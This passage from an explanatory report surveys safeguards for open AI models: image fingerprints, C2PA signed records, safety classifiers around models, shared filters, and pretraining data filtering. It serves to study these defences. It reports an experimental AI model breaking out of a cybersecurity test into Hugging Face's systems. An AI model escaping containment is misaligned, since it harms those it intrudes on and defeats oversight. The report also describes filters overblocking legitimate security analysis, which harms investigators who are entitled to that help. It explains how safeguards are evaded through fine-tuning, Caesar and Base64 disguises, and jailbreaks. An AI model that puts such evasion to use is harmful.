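A fingerprint can do the same job without changing the picture. Software calculates a short code from a shrunken version of the picture, so that near-identical pictures get near-identical codes, and searches a database for the closest match. This becomes less reliable as the database grows. Suppose a code has 64 bits and the software accepts a match if no more than 8 differ. Two unrelated codes would match by chance about 2.8 times in ten billion, so a search of ten billion stored pictures would return about three false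 matches on average. Real pictures resemble one another more than random codes do, so the true number would probably be higher. Young and colleagues therefore suggest that people review fingerprint matches by hand and reserve them for investigations.

Somebody also has to pay for the store of records and keep it running for decades. It is still unclear whether it should be one central collection or many linked ones. The store won't contain pictures that people generate at home unless they choose to register them.

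### Proving that a photograph is genuine

Signed records can also identify real photographs instead of AI-made ones. This requires no cooperation from the makers of open models. If a newspaper asks for a signed original from a camera, it doesn't matter which generator a forger used or whether anyone removed its safeguards.

Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023, and Google, Nikon and Canon have since released their own devices with it. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's cameras sign still pictures when they are taken. They can also check that the subject was three-dimensional, because otherwise a forger could photograph a fake on a screen. Publishers can also sign their material. In October 2026 the British government announced a trial of signed records on its own material, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

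Young and colleagues caution that an ordinary offline camera can't give high-confidence results without a secure chip, as the Nikon case illustrates. They also describe an attack that needs no forgery. Someone makes a trivial change to a genuine photograph with an AI tool, then posts the result with an accurate record of the AI editing. If a platform reduces that record to an "AI" label, it helps discredit a real picture. Showing the original and the edited area would let viewers judge for themselves, but few people will see those details if the platform deletes the record on upload.

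### What it costs people without a record

The more genuine pictures have records, the more suspicious the others look. Take the newspaper from the previous section, which receives 300 AI-made pictures and 700 genuine ones. If s is the share of genuine pictures with a valid camera record, p is again the share of all pictures that are AI-made, and no AI-made picture has such a record, then

P(AI-made, given no camera record) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

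With p at 30%, the probability that an unsigned picture is fake is 31% when 5% of genuine pictures are signed, 46% when half are, and 81% when 90% are. In the last case, the newspaper can accept the 630 signed pictures with some confidence, but the unsigned ones include 70 genuine pictures and 300 fakes. Those 70 will tend to come from people with old phones, or from witnesses who removed the record for their own safety.

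Some suspicion of files without signed records is deliberate. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that because anyone can remove a record, removal carries no penalty unless viewers treat a missing record as a reason for doubt. Doubting unsigned files is fair only if nearly everyone is able to sign theirs.

The time and place in a signed record can identify a witness or a journalist's source, and a certificate unique to one camera can link all the pictures it takes. Under the standard, people can delete some sensitive details, and products should let creators and publishers opt in, but the World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that products may not respect this. The group also notes that C2PA's own assessment of harms includes the enforced suppression of speech.

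Privacy and security also conflict in the design. Pixel phones leave the location outside the hash so that users can delete it, but this lets a forger change it. C2PA made revocation checks optional because the permitted method requires asking about one certificate at a time, which can reveal what someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that checkers download the whole list of revoked certificates, which is more private, but the specification forbids this.

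In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) proposes a remedy based on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which prove a fact without disclosing the data behind it. A photographer could prove that a trusted authority had certified the camera and that the picture hadn't changed, without disclosing which camera took it. Paquin says this is compatible with the current specification.

### Who decides which signatures count

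Checkers accept only certificates that trace back to the trust list, so whoever runs the list has considerable power. C2PA introduced the list with version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024, but for some time kept only an unofficial internal list, according to a C2PA white paper (2025). The conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, now manages the trust list. A product has to pass an evaluation before a listed authority will issue it a certificate. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, and each certificate on it will lapse on its expiry date.

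Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme, whose requirements C2PA calls stringent, relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the source code. Since version 2.3, a certificate can show how secure the signing environment is. This could give files signed on a home computer a recognised but lower status, if checkers start to display the difference clearly.

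Large companies run the coalition. Its steering committee includes Meta, Sony and OpenAI. Sony has been a member since 2022 and is now co-chair, and OpenAI announced in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it was joining. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also take part. As of April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues noted, C2PA was neither a government nor an international standard, although the container that holds its manifests follows a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists several competing formats, including SEAL, which is fully open source.

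Chinese companies have only partly adopted C2PA. TikTok, which China's ByteDance created, adopted Content Credentials in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and is a member of the coalition. In the September test, files from CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, had verifiable records, while files from Kling, a generator made by the Chinese company Kuaishou, had only unsigned metadata and a visible mark. Chinese law requires its own metadata labels, so a developer there can comply without joining C2PA. But for checkers abroad to trust its signatures, the developer would still have to pass the coalition's evaluation and get a certificate from a listed authority.

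## Filters that run around a model, and who maintains them

Watermarks and signed records identify AI content after someone has made it. A safety filter can act earlier by stopping a harmful request before the model answers it or a harmful answer before the user reads it.

### One request through a filtered system

Suppose a small company builds a homework assistant on an open-weight model. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, describe the usual arrangement, with one classifier in front of the model and another behind it. If the company also checks images and employs reviewers, a request goes through these steps:

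1. A *prompt classifier* reads the user's message and gives it a score or a label. If the score is above a threshold the company has chosen, the application refuses the request or sends it for a closer check.
2. The model writes its answer.
3. An *output classifier* reads the answer, usually together with the prompt.
4. If the user uploads a picture or the model makes one, software compares the picture's fingerprint with a list of known abuse images.
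5. The application logs each flag and what it did about it.
6. A person reviews flagged items, reports illegal material to the authorities, and adjusts the threshold if too many flags are wrong.

The output classifier is there because a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a harmful answer. It slows the application, since a second model has to check the text before the user sees it. Some filters therefore score each token as the main model generates it, so the application can cut an answer off midway.

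Any host of an open-weight model can also attach a filter that uses the model's internal activations. *PGuard* (2026) describes one that calculates a risk score from these activations as the model processes and generates text, so it does not require a second large model. In its developers' tests, it was about as accurate on text prompts as a separate filter with eight billion parameters. Only the provider could attach such a filter to a closed model.

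### Fixed categories and written policies

Most of these classifiers are language models. Their developers fine-tune a fairly small general model on thousands of prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, the code of the category it falls under. The categories in version 3 include violent crime, weapons and elections. Google's ShieldGemma has only four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment.

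Categories like these suit developers whose rules match them. A children's app and a crime-fiction site need different rules about violence, and neither can easily adapt a ready-made classifier to its own rules. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's AI team, made its Qwen3Guard filters somewhat more flexible by adding a third label, "controversial", which a strict application can treat as unsafe and a lenient one as safe.

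A classifier trained on labelled examples isn't given the rule that the labellers followed. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the rule means collecting new examples and training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that instead read a written policy each time they run. The developer supplies the policy and the text to check, and the model returns a decision along with its reasoning about how the policy applies. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it the same afternoon without retraining the model.

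This flexibility makes each check slower and more expensive. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate on a complex risk. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test that applied several policies to each text and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. The larger model got 46% right and the smaller one 44%. GPT-5, a far bigger general model, got 43% with reasoning on.

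The reasoning helps a developer see why a policy produced an odd result, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model decided. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy.

Other developers have since tried to keep the written policy and drop the delay. In 2026 the company Zentropi released CoPE-B-A4B, which accepts long policies and, ROOST reports, is fast and cheap enough to run on a busy platform. (ROOST, a non-profit that distributes free safety tools, comes up again below.)

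### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so even a good filter's flags can be mostly wrong. Suppose a host receives a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests, a share known as *recall*, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 900 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are right.

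The share of flags that are right is the filter's *precision*. If b is the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = br / [br + (1 − b)f]

With the same filter, precision depends heavily on b:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 99% |

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the host does with flagged requests. If it blocks them all, it turns away 11 legitimate requests for each harmful one. That is worth doing only if stopping a harmful request matters more than 11 times as much as serving a legitimate one, which is easy to argue for help with a biological weapon but not for rude language. If people instead review the flagged requests at a minute each, they need about 180 hours per million requests.

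A second filter can remove most of the false flags. For risks such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers on everything and passes only what they flag to a slower model that reasons about the policy. Suppose the second model in the example correctly confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. It then confirms 855 of the 900 harmful requests and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so 63% of the remaining flags are right. The slower model processes only about 1% of the traffic. Even so, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of all its computing for some launches on this kind of reasoning.

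A false positive rate of 1% is also optimistic. In the *PGuard* tests, versions of that filter wrongly stopped between 3.7% and 5.1% of ordinary, harmless text requests. Both versions of Qwen3Guard stopped more. If a filter with 90% recall had a false positive rate of 3.7%, about one in 40 of the requests it stopped among the million would be harmful.

### How the open filters compare

Researchers usually rate filters with a single number, F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

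F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 depends on the mix of prompts in the test. The filter in the example would score 94% on a test in which half the prompts were harmful, but only 15% on the million requests. F1 scores can rank filters on the same test, but they don't predict how many of a filter's flags will be correct in real use.

The broadest recent comparison by people who weren't promoting a filter of their own comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*. They ran 18 filters on almost 2,000 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them harmful, and on the answers that four small models gave. They also repeated the analysis on just those prompts that a user had disguised with a simple cipher or encoding. Six of the filters show the range of results:

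| Filter | F1 on all prompts | F1 on answers | F1 on disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91% | 84% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87% | 81% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 67% | 63% | 49% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 60% | 58% | 47% |

Two of the best-known filters, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma, scored lower in the first column than a program that flagged every prompt, which would score about 70%. Llama Guard 4 missed a lot of harmful text, while ShieldGemma flagged a lot of harmless text. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference between old and new filters, since ShieldGemma's developers used 10,500 examples and Qwen3Guard's used 1.19 million.

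PolyGuard had the highest score on prompts. It caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. On the million requests in the example, that would mean about 900 correct flags and 91,000 wrong ones.

No filter scored above 55% on disguised prompts, and the results are worse than they look. ShieldGemma's two sizes got identical scores, which suggests that they flagged nearly everything. The disguises included the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, and Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. Neither takes any skill to use, and a capable model can often decode both. An application could decode Base64 before filtering, but users can invent new disguises faster than developers can add decoders.

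Some of the ranking may reflect how Wu and colleagues built the test. Three Chinese language models, one of them from the Qwen family, voted on which texts were harmful. Many of the top filters are also built on Qwen models, so they may classify texts similarly to the Qwen model that voted. The gap between the best and worst filters is too wide for this to explain fully.

### Filters outside English

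Filters don't always work best in English. All but one of the 18 filters scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds something similar for the refusals that developers train into closed models, where 22 of 61 model configurations were easier to manipulate in English than in languages with little training data.

Filters do much worse in languages that their developers have largely ignored. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) started with questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. They used language models to turn these questions into safety policies and into conversations that either kept to a policy or broke it. They then translated the policies and conversations into ten African languages and discarded poor translations.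 They tested each filter with everything in English, with only the conversation translated, and with both translated.

| Filter | F1, all in English | F1, conversation translated | F1, both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95% | 81% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 64% | 30% | 42% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50% | 45% | 38% |

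The test favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because the right answer depends on a policy and the other three filters apply their own categories. Comparing results within each row is therefore more informative than comparing rows. Most filters lost accuracy when the conversation was not in English. OpenAI's larger model lost far more when the policy was translated too, so developers have reason to keep the policy in English even if their users write in Yoruba.

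The results also varied widely between languages. With everything translated, the models misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. DeepSeek's general-purpose model scored 81% under the same conditions, slightly better than any dedicated filter. But it has 671 billion parameters, so running it on every request would be expensive.

### Who benefits from a filter that users can remove

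Anyone who runs the model privately can leave out the filter, however accurate it is. Offenders who swap abuse models on dark-web forums, for example, will not install Llama Guard.

Filters are useful to people who run models for others. Many people use open-weight models through these hosts. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. A company that hosts such a model can't count on it to refuse harmful requests (Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks), but the company can add its own filter.

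Small application developers benefit even more. A large company can hire people to label a million examples, but a three-person firm that runs a chatbot for teenagers can't, and it has a lot to lose if the chatbot encourages a user to self-harm. Social networks can run the same classifiers on posts, whether people or models wrote them, which gives the networks some protection against text from unfiltered models.

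François and colleagues chose to focus on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. Filters suit these cases well. Someone who asks a public chatbot for a fake nude of a classmate may give up if a filter blocks the request, and most developers whose products cause harm did not intend it. A filter that stops only these people can still prevent a lot of harm, unless many of them switch to an unfiltered model.

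### When a filter stops the defenders

In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face. To understand the attack, Hugging Face needed to analyse the malicious code the model had used. Hall reports that the company first tried commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked them from analysing some of the code. It turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

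The restrictions may have been separate filters, refusals trained into the models, or both. In each case, malicious code looks identical whether an attacker or an investigator pastes it into the prompt, so a classifier that sees only the text can't tell them apart. Lowering the threshold to catch more attackers therefore blocks more investigators too. The investigators may also have less time, since they are trying to find out what a live intruder has done.

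The incident shows that overblocking can harm security as well as business, though one case doesn't show how often this happens. Overblocking also pushes lawful users towards models without restrictions, which gives developers a reason to leave an agreement on safeguards.

Providers can refuse fewer legitimate requests by checking who is asking. Some give approved security researchers a less restricted version. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that this access is much harder to get for academics who study attacks than for those who work on defence. It also takes time to arrange, so it doesn't help a company that has just found an intruder. That company can run an open-weight model on its own machine without anyone's approval. Hosts and application developers can make similar distinctions in a written policy. They could, for example, allow a verified security team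 to submit malicious code for analysis but still forbid requests to improve it.

### Who builds the shared filters

A filter goes out of date as users find ways around it, models learn to handle new file types, and new harms appear. Somebody has to collect its mistakes, retrain it and publish the results.

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco to discuss which open tools were missing. Participants came from organizations including Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Hugging Face. François and colleagues published the results of this Columbia convening in June 2025, with a comparison of about 20 open filters and related tools. Most worked only in English, and none handled video or speech. There was no standard way to document or test the tools, so each developer had to find the tools' faults alone.

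Perspective API, a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity, shows why shared tests matter. Early versions gave higher scores to comments that contained words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in abusive training examples. Researchers later found that it gave higher scores to German text than to text in other languages. Every site that relied on the service had the same problems until somebody tested for them.

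The convening asked for clearer guidance, more languages and more control for developers. Unlike the convening, ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) has staff who can build things. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and its founders include Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported that ROOST had raised more than $27 million. ROOST later put the total at $28.5 million in cash and in-kind contributions.

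ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists three main products. Osprey is a rules engine that lets a platform detect and stop abuse, such as spam networks, in real time. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it, and by 2026 it was processing more than 50 million events a day, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*. Coop is a console where reviewers examine flagged material. ROOST bought technology from the start-up Cove with donors' money, then announced both tools in July 2025 as free, open-source software. The third product, the ROOST Model Community, distributes open classifiers and advice on using them.

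So far, ROOST's own software mostly helps platforms deal with users and posts, and the filters that run around a model still come from companies. *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, by Ponak, explains that the French company Mistral built its Shieldstral filter to screen its own fine-tuning data and to check the inputs and outputs of its own models. Mistral had already paid for the filter, so it could give it away at little extra cost. This fits Varian's prediction that the party with the most to gain builds the shared tool and the others free-ride.

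The arrangement has produced good free filters quickly, but it leaves gaps where no company has enough to gain. Mila (2026), a Canadian research institute, says few open tools can spot the harms chatbots can do to young people who treat them as friends. It signed an agreement with ROOST in the spring of 2026 to build some, and the two have since released a filter that detects signs of suicidal thinking. There is a similar gap for the African languages in the UbuntuGuard test, but nobody has yet announced a comparable project for them.

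A second weakness is that a filter's maker may stop maintaining it. If OpenAI stopped maintaining gpt-oss-safeguard, the model's licence would let others retrain it, but they wouldn't have OpenAI's labelled data or its record of the model's failures in use. ROOST could take over maintaining an abandoned filter, but that would cost far more than listing the model, and ROOST would have to raise the money largely from companies that compete with one another.

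### What made lists of known files work

Technology companies have shared one kind of filter for much longer. In 2009 Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, which fingerprints images so that near-identical copies match. Analysts at organizations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, confirm that an image shows child abuse and add its fingerprint to a list. Companies check their users' uploads against the list, without needing to hold the original images, and block and report any match.

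In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist images and videos. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, now runs it.

Three conditions made the child-abuse lists succeed. Almost every country outlaws the material, so companies didn't have to negotiate what belonged on a list. A trusted body with legal permission to handle the images judged them for the companies. And comparing fingerprints takes very little computing power, even for billions of files.

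According to Thorn's *2025 impact report*, 86 companies used the American non-profit's detection tools that year to process 415.3 billion files. They found 5.3 million suspected abuse files, or about one in 78,000. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the files would have raised more than four billion false alarms. Because abuse files are so rare, a tool is usable only if its error rate is tiny, which matching files against known abuse material can achieve.

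The database of terrorist content lacks the first condition, because governments disagree about who is a terrorist. Its founders reduced the problem by starting with groups on a United Nations sanctions list. Context also matters more, because the same clip may be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on a human-rights group's account, with the same fingerprint in both places.

Critics of both kinds of list complain mainly that outsiders can't inspect them. There is good reason for the secrecy, since offenders could test their files against a published list, but a person whose harmless file matches may never learn why it disappeared. A mistake also affects everyone who uses the list. In December 2008, the Internet Watch Foundation added a Wikipedia article about a rock album, which included the album's cover picture of a naked child, to a related list of web addresses. Major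 British internet providers blocked the article until the Foundation reversed its decision a few days later.

In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026), the Foundation's chief technology officer, rejects as myths the claims that technology for detecting abuse images can be used for mass surveillance and that it breaks encryption. Whether it can be used for surveillance depends on the people who keep the lists, because the software will match any file whose fingerprint they add. In November 2026, 17 years after PhotoDNA appeared, ROOST began an independent study that should provide better evidence of how accurately these tools detect abuse images.

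### Could the same approach work for prompts?

Hash lists work because people share the same files again and again. They are less useful for text, because a user can phrase a harmful request in many ways, a model writes a different answer each time, and changing one word defeats an exact match. Software can compare meanings instead of words, but then it makes the same kind of judgement as a classifier, with the same kinds of error.

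A hash list also can't recognise an image that a model has just generated. It helps once an analyst has seen the image and other people start sharing it. Hash matching is therefore most useful to services that host image models when they check uploads, where it can stop users from putting known abuse images into an editing tool.

The nearest equivalent for text would be a shared list of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. People copy jailbreaks from one another, so a list would catch some. But rewording one takes a minute, and another model can do it automatically.

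The other conditions are hard to reproduce as well. Possessing an abuse image is a crime almost whatever the purpose, but whether the code that Hugging Face wanted to analyse was dangerous or necessary depended on who was using it. A body that judged disputed prompts would need to read people's private conversations, whereas companies can check an image against a list without sending it to anyone. Running a language model on every request also takes far more computation than comparing image fingerprints.

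Open filters also lack the secrecy that protects hash lists. As with a published watermark detector, an attacker can run a private copy and test against it without limit, then send a wording that passes to any host that uses the same filter. Each weakness therefore becomes more valuable to attackers as more hosts share the filter. Hosts can limit the damage by fine-tuning their copies on private data or adding a second filter from another developer, but both add to the cost that sharing was meant to reduce.

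Written policies are easier to share than lists of prompts. Anyone can read a policy, object to a rule in it and adapt it to local law, and a correction takes effect as soon as a host installs the new text. Shared policies would address much of the complaint about opacity. A group of hosts could publish a common policy with a few thousand test cases, and each could check whether its filter applies the policy correctly in the languages its users speak. Governments would still disagree about many of the rules, but a host could see which ones it was accepting.

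## Safeguards trained into the weights

Safeguards trained into a model's weights remain even when a user runs it without the surrounding filters. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. Refusals are easy to add but also easy to remove. Teaching the model the missing knowledge is harder, especially when the relevant text is hard to find.

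### Why refusals come off easily

A language model learns in two main stages. During *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token in at least hundreds of billions of tokens of text, and acquires most of its knowledge and skills. During *post-training*, developers use far fewer examples to turn it into an assistant and teach it to decline some requests. Post-training changes how the model responds without removing much of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. A little more training can undo the changes made in post-training.

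In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how easily modifications could remove the safeguards from 21 open-weight models. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. They then tried nine kinds of modification on each model, with dozens of settings for each. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but had lost most of their ability.

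Every model ended with a score above 0.74. Models with seven or eight billion parameters and no special protection scored 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller set of tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.88 and 0.93, so larger size did not protect them. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, though by less.

Refusals still stop people who use a model as they find it, and they give hosts a first layer of protection.

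### Training a model to resist modification

Some developers try to make refusals harder to remove. One method, TAR, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still fails at harmful tasks after an attack. The merge-adversarial training described earlier protects watermarks in a similar way. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations and the model can't continue coherently.

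The inventors of such methods often report that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights based on a small batch of examples. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Inventors tend to test a defence against the attacks it was designed for, but an attacker can choose a different one.

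They tested five protected versions of a Llama model that other researchers had published, then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability. The published TAR model came closest, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the general test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected model.

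The defences did better against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. With carefully chosen settings, one defence cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, although it helped a Llama model much less. Such training may therefore be useful against accidental damage, such as when a company fine-tunes a model on data it hasn't fully checked.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

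O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, tried removing dangerous material before pretraining. They chose biology that is relevant to weapons, and designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the list from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern and go straight into the training set.
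2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter removes those that score above a threshold and keeps the rest, such as an ordinary article on flu vaccination.

The word search takes little computation and leaves less than a tenth of the documents for the classifier to check. The classifier therefore used only about 0.83% as much computation as training the model did.

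The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they removed every document the blocklist caught from the first 500 billion tokens, about 8% of documents. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific and instructional text. For this part, the strictest version used only the blocklist, which removed about 9% of documents, while another version used both stages, which removed about 5%.

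O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so they dropped questions that models could guess without reading them. They also created a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

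The models were weak by 2025 standards, and the test covers facts rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can remove a narrow area of knowledge for less than 1% of the cost of training, without measurably harming the model's other abilities.

### How much retraining a filtered model withstands

The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as long as the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles had no effect on them because the articles didn't cover the missing subject. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, because the knowledge it hid was still in the weights.

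The protection looks much smaller when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these attacks would need about $50 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, but they argue that obtaining good data is the greater obstacle. Their attack used documents from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need.

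Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, examined a case where the data is freely available. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences the way ordinary language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.20 without the filter but by only 0.07 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 with or without the filter.

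Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, using at most about $80 of computing time. The sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would avoid the cost that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on. Some models already in use were filtered in a similar way. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for the open version of the protein model ESM3 excludes many viral proteins. The tests measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm, but they suggest that filtering the training data of such models does little unless somebody also controls access to the removed data.

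Developers of general language models, including Google and Meta, also filter their training data for harmful content. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned such filtering had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that it worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection the filtering gives.

### When the user supplies the information

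A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered them poorly from memory but well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A user could supply such information by attaching documents or connecting the model to a search engine.

It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. Someone who has found the right paper already has the information, and the researchers designed the questions so that a layperson could answer them with the summary at hand. The test shows that the models can answer questions about a text they are given, which is easier than combining twenty papers into a workable plan. A more capable model might manage the harder task too.

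Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even when it was given the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. Trying to replace the missing knowledge with false information didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores.

### Finer filters and active suppression

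Later work has tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. Because real hazards are difficult to test in small models, much of this work uses medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A history book with one paragraph on surgery would lose only that paragraph. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this had the same effect on medical text as cutting the computing power used for training to 1/7,000. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting it to 1/30. The token-filtered model gave confused answers to health questions, such as calling bone cysts a type of bacteria.

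Rathi and Radford found that token filtering helped a model learn which questions to refuse, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise them. After the same refusal training, their token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary ones.

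Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and train the model to be bad at the unwanted subject. They first filter out the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the text. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they then take one step in the wrong direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(kept text)

suppression: θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(removed text)

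Here θ is the model's weights, ℓ is its prediction error, η is the size of an ordinary step and c makes the suppression step larger. An ordinary step reduces the error and a suppression step increases it. The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, is needed for each model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtered documents | Filtered tokens | Filtered documents, then unlearning | Filtered documents with suppression |
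|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Unlearning, an attempt to erase the knowledge after pretraining, barely helped, while suppression during pretraining multiplied the work needed for an attack by 20 in the largest model. Yet two million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen novels, or 0.01% of what the model was trained on. In a longer attack, the suppressed model also lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

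The table is less favourable to token filtering than Rathi and Radford's results. Their largest token-filtered model needed almost nine times as much retraining as the document-filtered one, compared with about twice as much in the table. The two teams used models of different sizes and removed different amounts of text, so it is unclear why their results differ. Nobody has tried either method on a model close to the size of the leading open-weight models.

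*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another way to remove unwanted knowledge, which is to confine it to a small set of weights that the developer can delete before release. A developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced one. The paper's experiments removed knowledge of Spanish or of Wikipedia's biology articles from models with at most 254 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2026 study of the same kind of method in models with up to five billion parameters.

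### Why hacking is harder to leave out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and less well on general tendencies. They discuss two studies in which models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because the models hadn't learned to recognise what they should avoid.

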